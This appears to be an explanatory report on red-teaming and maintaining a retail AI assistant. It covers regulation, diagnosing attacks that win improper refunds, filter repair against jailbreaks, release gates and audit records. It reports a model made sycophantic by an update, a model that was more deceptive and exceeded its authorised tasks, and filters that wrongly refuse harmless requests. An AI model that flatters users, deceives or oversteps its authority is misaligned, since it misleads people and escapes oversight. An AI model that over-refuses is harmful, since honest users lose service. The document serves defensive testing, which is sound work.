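Providers of high-risk systems must also have a post-market monitoring system, based on a written plan, to collect and review experience from the use of their systems and spot any need for immediate correction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the European Commission to publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

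The amendment also delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their main requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The monitoring duty is in a different part of the Act, but it will have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

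Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. This could discourage some providers from redesigning an old system, even when doing so would make it safer.

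The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the listed uses don't include answering questions about kettles or paying small refunds. Being based in Britain would not by itself exempt the shop, since the Act also covers operators outside the EU whose systems' output is used there.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to a device's software and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that stay within it do not need a new application. The EU's definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect, because it excludes changes planned for in the original assessment. The shop's table of tests applies the same idea on a small scale, since staff decide which tests each kind of change needs before anyone is in a hurry to release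 one.

Illinois law imposes some duties on AI developers at fixed intervals and others when a model changes. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers developers of the most capable models. They must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

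The audits apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require such an audit. The shop's vendor might need an audit, but the shop would not. An auditor would check whether the vendor had complied with the Act, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, so even a perfect audit would not show whether a customer could talk the assistant into an improper refund.

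## Acting on a failed test

In one weekly run of the shop's frozen set, nine of the 200 attacks get an improper refund. Only one attack worked the week before, and it still works, so eight results have changed, all from failure to success. If nothing in the system had changed, eight changed results would all go the same way less than 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.008). That p-value is still above the strict threshold the shop needs because it tests every week, so the red team has to check whether the failure is real.

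### From the failure to its cause

The team first saves the logs and a snapshot of the configuration so that later edits can't destroy the evidence. It checks the grader's verdicts against the refund tool's records, then reruns the nine attacks on the mirrored copy. A single rerun would prove little, because an attack that works 20% of the time needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of working at least once. If the team runs each attack 20 times, at a cost of £14.40, and 56 of the 180 attempts end in an improper refund, it has confirmed the failure.

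If the attacks had worked only on the live system, the team could not have dismissed them as a fluke. The copy might have lacked a fallback model, or the fault might have affected only some of the vendor's servers, as Anthropic's routing error did in 2025. The team would have needed to repeat the attacks on the live system over several sessions.

Staff should limit the damage before they look for the cause. Within minutes, the shop can start sending every refund above £50 to a clerk, and the blue team can search old logs for customers who have already used the same trick.

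To find the cause, the team compares the new snapshot with the one from the last run that passed. Suppose the two differences are a system prompt that a manager shortened and 300 manuals that a supplier sent. The team tests every combination of these changes on the copy, with 180 attempts per combination.

| Prompt | Documents | Improper refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4 (2%) |
| New | Old | 7 (4%) |
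| Old | New | 5 (3%) |
| New | New | 56 (31%) |

The manager had deleted a line saying that refunds above £50 need a photograph, because the returns policy already said so. The manuals then pushed the returns policy out of the search results. Either change alone would have left the model with one copy of the rule, so both would have passed if tested separately.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra change, so five changes make 32. With that many, the team can narrow the search by restoring half of the old settings at a time. If the attacks still work after the team has restored all the old settings, the cause is probably outside the snapshot, most likely in the vendor's model.

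A real investigation can be much slower. When Anthropic looked into the complaints about Claude Code, it found that three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug that cleared the model's reasoning, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it. The engineers found the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

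### Choosing a response

| Response | Speed | Side effects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Minutes | Honest customers lose it too | Until someone switches it back on |
| Narrow a tool's permissions | Minutes to hours | Some legitimate requests need a person | Through changes to the model and prompt |
| Roll back | Minutes for a prompt, longer for a model | Old faults return and improvements disappear | Until the old version is gone or another part changes |
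| Edit the prompt | Minutes | Unrelated answers may change | Often only until an attacker rewords the attack or the model changes |
| Update a filter | Minutes to days | The filter blocks some honest messages | Until attackers find a form it doesn't recognise |
| Retrain the model or a filter | Hours to weeks | Other refusals may weaken, and detectors may need adjusting | Until the next retraining or a new kind of attack |

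The quickest response is rarely the best permanent one, so the shop will usually need two. Sending refunds to a clerk stops the losses today. Later in the week, developers can change the refund tool so that it rejects any payment above £50 without a photograph. The rule will then apply whichever passages the search program fetches for the model, although the tool can't check whether the photograph is genuine.

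Rolling back is attractive because the old version has already passed a test, but the shop's other parts may have changed since then, and perhaps nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. The old version may also be vulnerable to attacks that the newer one resists. Rolling back also can't recover money already refunded or undo the leak of an address.

The shop can't roll back if the vendor has retired the old version or changed the model without changing its name. It then has to choose one of the other responses or switch to another model. To prepare for this, it could keep a tested alternative ready, such as an open model whose weights it has saved.

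### Repairing a filter from a few examples

A filter that blocks only one wording of an attack lets other wordings through. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposes a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few have been observed. A language model summarises how an observed jailbreak works, then writes similar ones aimed at other harmful goals, about 1,000 for each type of attack. The most effective of the five repairs tested was to train an input filter on these examples together with harmless messages.

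With one example from each type of attack, this repair cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and that of altered versions, such as ones using a different code, by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the invented examples. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded an average of about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the observed jailbreaks and 1.3% with the full set of invented ones. Automatically written pattern rules also worked well against similar attacks but much less well against altered ones.

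All five repairs made the system refuse more harmless messages. Retraining the filter caused the smallest increase, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training it on harmless messages from the same collection they used for testing probably helped. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it where a single failure can do serious harm. It is therefore better suited to protecting small refunds than to protecting customers' addresses.

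### Automated repair and wrongly refused requests

Later systems automate more of the process. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025), GPT-4o checks each answer before the user sees it. It blocks any answer it finds harmful, and another model writes a rule to stop similar requests earlier. Some rules block messages that match certain patterns of words, and others block messages whose embeddings are close to that of a known attack.

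Over five trials with 520 harmful requests each, an average of 0.27% of attacks succeeded, and the system wrote about 240 rules per trial. Slater points out that the model checking the answers stopped most of the attacks. When he froze the rules and tried them on new requests, the rules alone stopped 68.5%. All the requests were direct, single messages, so the trials provide no evidence about long conversations or hostile reviews.

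The learned rules wrongly blocked 4.38% of harmless requests on average. At that rate, the shop would turn away about 44,000 honest customers in its million sessions to stop 100 attacks. In single runs, pattern rules alone blocked 5.00% of harmless requests and similarity rules alone blocked none, but the similarity rules also stopped far fewer attacks early. One pattern rule blocks anyone who asks how to pick a lock, including people locked out of their own house.

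The rate of wrongful refusals depends partly on the model behind the filter. With three models that already refused some harmful requests, the system wrote fewer rules and wrongly blocked 0.38% to 2.31% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made filter, wrongly flagged 43.08% of harmless requests from the same collection. The shop has to measure wrongful refusals on its own customers' messages. It needs many legitimate ones, because even if 50 all go through, the true refusal rate could still be almost 6%.

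Automated repair can also reduce wrongful refusals. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial filter at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, keeps those that are hard for the current filter and some easy ones, and retrains the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over about two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

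The original filter had blocked 66.9% of harmless messages that used role-play, apparently because it treated the style itself as suspicious. After retraining, it blocked 1.7% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. In the round on gambling, the filter blocked 8.8% of harmless messages when the team trained it only on hard examples, but 1.5% when they added some easy ones, mostly of the kind the filter already handled well.

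Slater warns that attackers could manipulate an automated repair loop by sending messages designed to provoke overly broad rules, which would block honest users. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each repair partly for this reason. A small shop could let software draft a new filter rule but have an employee read it before it takes effect.

### Why the whole set has to run again

Fixing one weakness can make another worse. In Sangfor's role-play round, an extra stage of training raised the filter's F1 score on all five threats it had learned so far, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on attacks disguised as mathematical symbols. (F1 goes from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless messages.) Sangfor's release rule did not count the drop because the filter had not yet been trained on that threat. The next round raised the score to 97.0.

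Under the rule, the shop releases a new filter if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before, a filter could lose 4 points on an earlier threat in each of three rounds and still pass every time. Ming and colleagues' results show no such decline on the earlier threats, but the shop should also compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

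Repairs can also disable detectors. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to read a customer's whole order history before paying a refund. Sessions with honest customers now look up six orders, which sets off the alert for unusual lookups all day. Staff raise the alert's threshold to stop the false alarms, and the alert no longer fires when an attacker searches through other people's orders.

After any repair, the shop should therefore run the original attacks and their variants, the whole regression set, the legitimate requests and the tests of its detectors. It should then add the new attack to the regression set. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing AI agents, has a rule that teams may add regression cases but never remove them, so that a repaired fault can't return unnoticed. The shop needs an exception for cases that a new returns policy has made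 legitimate. It should also date each version of the set and, when comparing results from two versions, use only the attacks that appear in both.

### The release gate

A release gate is a rule that stops a change from reaching users until it achieves the required test results. It should apply to repairs as well as new features. Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, propose a gate with three parts. A "production contract" states what the application must do, with measurable limits. Tests are grouped by risk, and each group gets its own score. A "compatibility gate" then compares the scores with the contract and triggers a review if any group falls short.

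One example is an assistant that writes software. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. If a new model writes better database code but gets the format of its output wrong, the gate blocks it, even if its average score has risen.

They tested the idea in the small trial described earlier (25 prompts, seven Claude models, three to five runs each), with prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output. They collected the answers manually through Claude's website, ran the code automatically where they could, and checked the formatting by hand. Some failures would have broken an application that read the output automatically. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

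Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory. They set the thresholds by intuition. They also chose the prompts by guessing what might go wrong, so they can't say how much of the models' behaviour the tests cover. The website didn't show exact model versions either. The trial shows that a small team can apply the method, but not that the gate's decisions would be correct. A gate also can't hold back a silent update that the vendor has already made, and can only alert the shop to respond.

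Results vary randomly between runs, so a single pass or fail is unreliable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* counts a test case as passed only if all k runs pass, with k between 3 and 5, and requires every safety case to pass. This is stricter than a single run but can still miss attacks that succeed only occasionally. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The shop would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

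*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, therefore allows three decisions: release, block, or send to a person if the results are inconclusive or the tests cover too little. The shop would often need a person to decide. Even if 200 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5%, above the 1% that the shop tolerates for refunds. To pass the gate, 300 different attacks would all have to fail.

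*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) also allows three decisions, but they are to promote a version, hold it or roll it back. It bases the decision on five measures and recommends combining scores for answer content with signals such as response time.

The gate also needs testing. *LLM Readiness Harness* damaged the prompts of a ticket-handling application, and its gate blocked every damaged version. In the most obvious cases, the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points. In a subtler case, overall success rose by 3 points while policy compliance fell by 8, so a gate that checked only overall success would have let the change through. The shop can run the same kind of test by deleting a refund rule from its mirrored copy and checking that the gate blocks the change.

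### When the tests looked good: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and could also encourage their anger or support impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

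OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but this was weak evidence because people often like an assistant that agrees with them. The shop's satisfaction scores would have the same flaw, since customers are likely to be pleased with an assistant that approves every refund.

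Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night as a quick but partial fix. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and removed the cause. OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old model. A customer whose vendor had retired the old version could only have edited the prompt.

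OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rest on testers' judgement and the metrics look good. Before then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. This time, poor results on behaviour did stop a release. But the company was also under heavy public scrutiny after that summer's incidents, so the case doesn't show that similar results would stop a release when there is less scrutiny.

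### What to keep for an auditor

An auditor who arrives a year later should be able to see what failed, what the shop did about it and who decided. For the April failure, the record might contain:

| Item | What the shop keeps |
|---|---|
| Snapshots | The configurations that passed, failed and passed again after the repair, each with the model's identifier, the prompt version and the time |
| Attacks | The full text of the nine attacks and their variants, the edition of the regression set, and the accounts and reviews they used |
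| Grader | The version of the program that checked the payments, the returns policy it applied, and any verdicts that people corrected |
| Results | Every attempt, including reruns, wrongly refused requests, and alerts that fired or failed to fire |
| Decision | The clerk's temporary checks, the new rule in the refund tool, the reasons for both, and any objections |
| Owner | The payments manager, the deadline for the repair, and the date she accepted the final test |

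Access to the attacks needs to be restricted, because some may still work elsewhere. The results should cover each attempt, since an auditor could not tell from totals alone which attacks had changed or whether the team had left out inconvenient runs. If a law requires a new assessment of the system after certain changes, the record also helps show whether the update was one of them.

The record should include objections, even those nobody can quantify, as the unease of OpenAI's testers shows. It should also include decisions to accept a risk or override the gate. If the payments manager accepts one attack that wins a £5 refund, she should write down the expected loss and a date to reconsider. Otherwise, the next person to see the failure won't know whether anyone chose to leave it unfixed.

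The auditor may not be able to repeat the test, because the vendor could have retired the model by then. The shop should save the original conversations and payment records. It should also store hashes of those files somewhere the testers can't edit, so that the auditor can check that nobody has altered the records.
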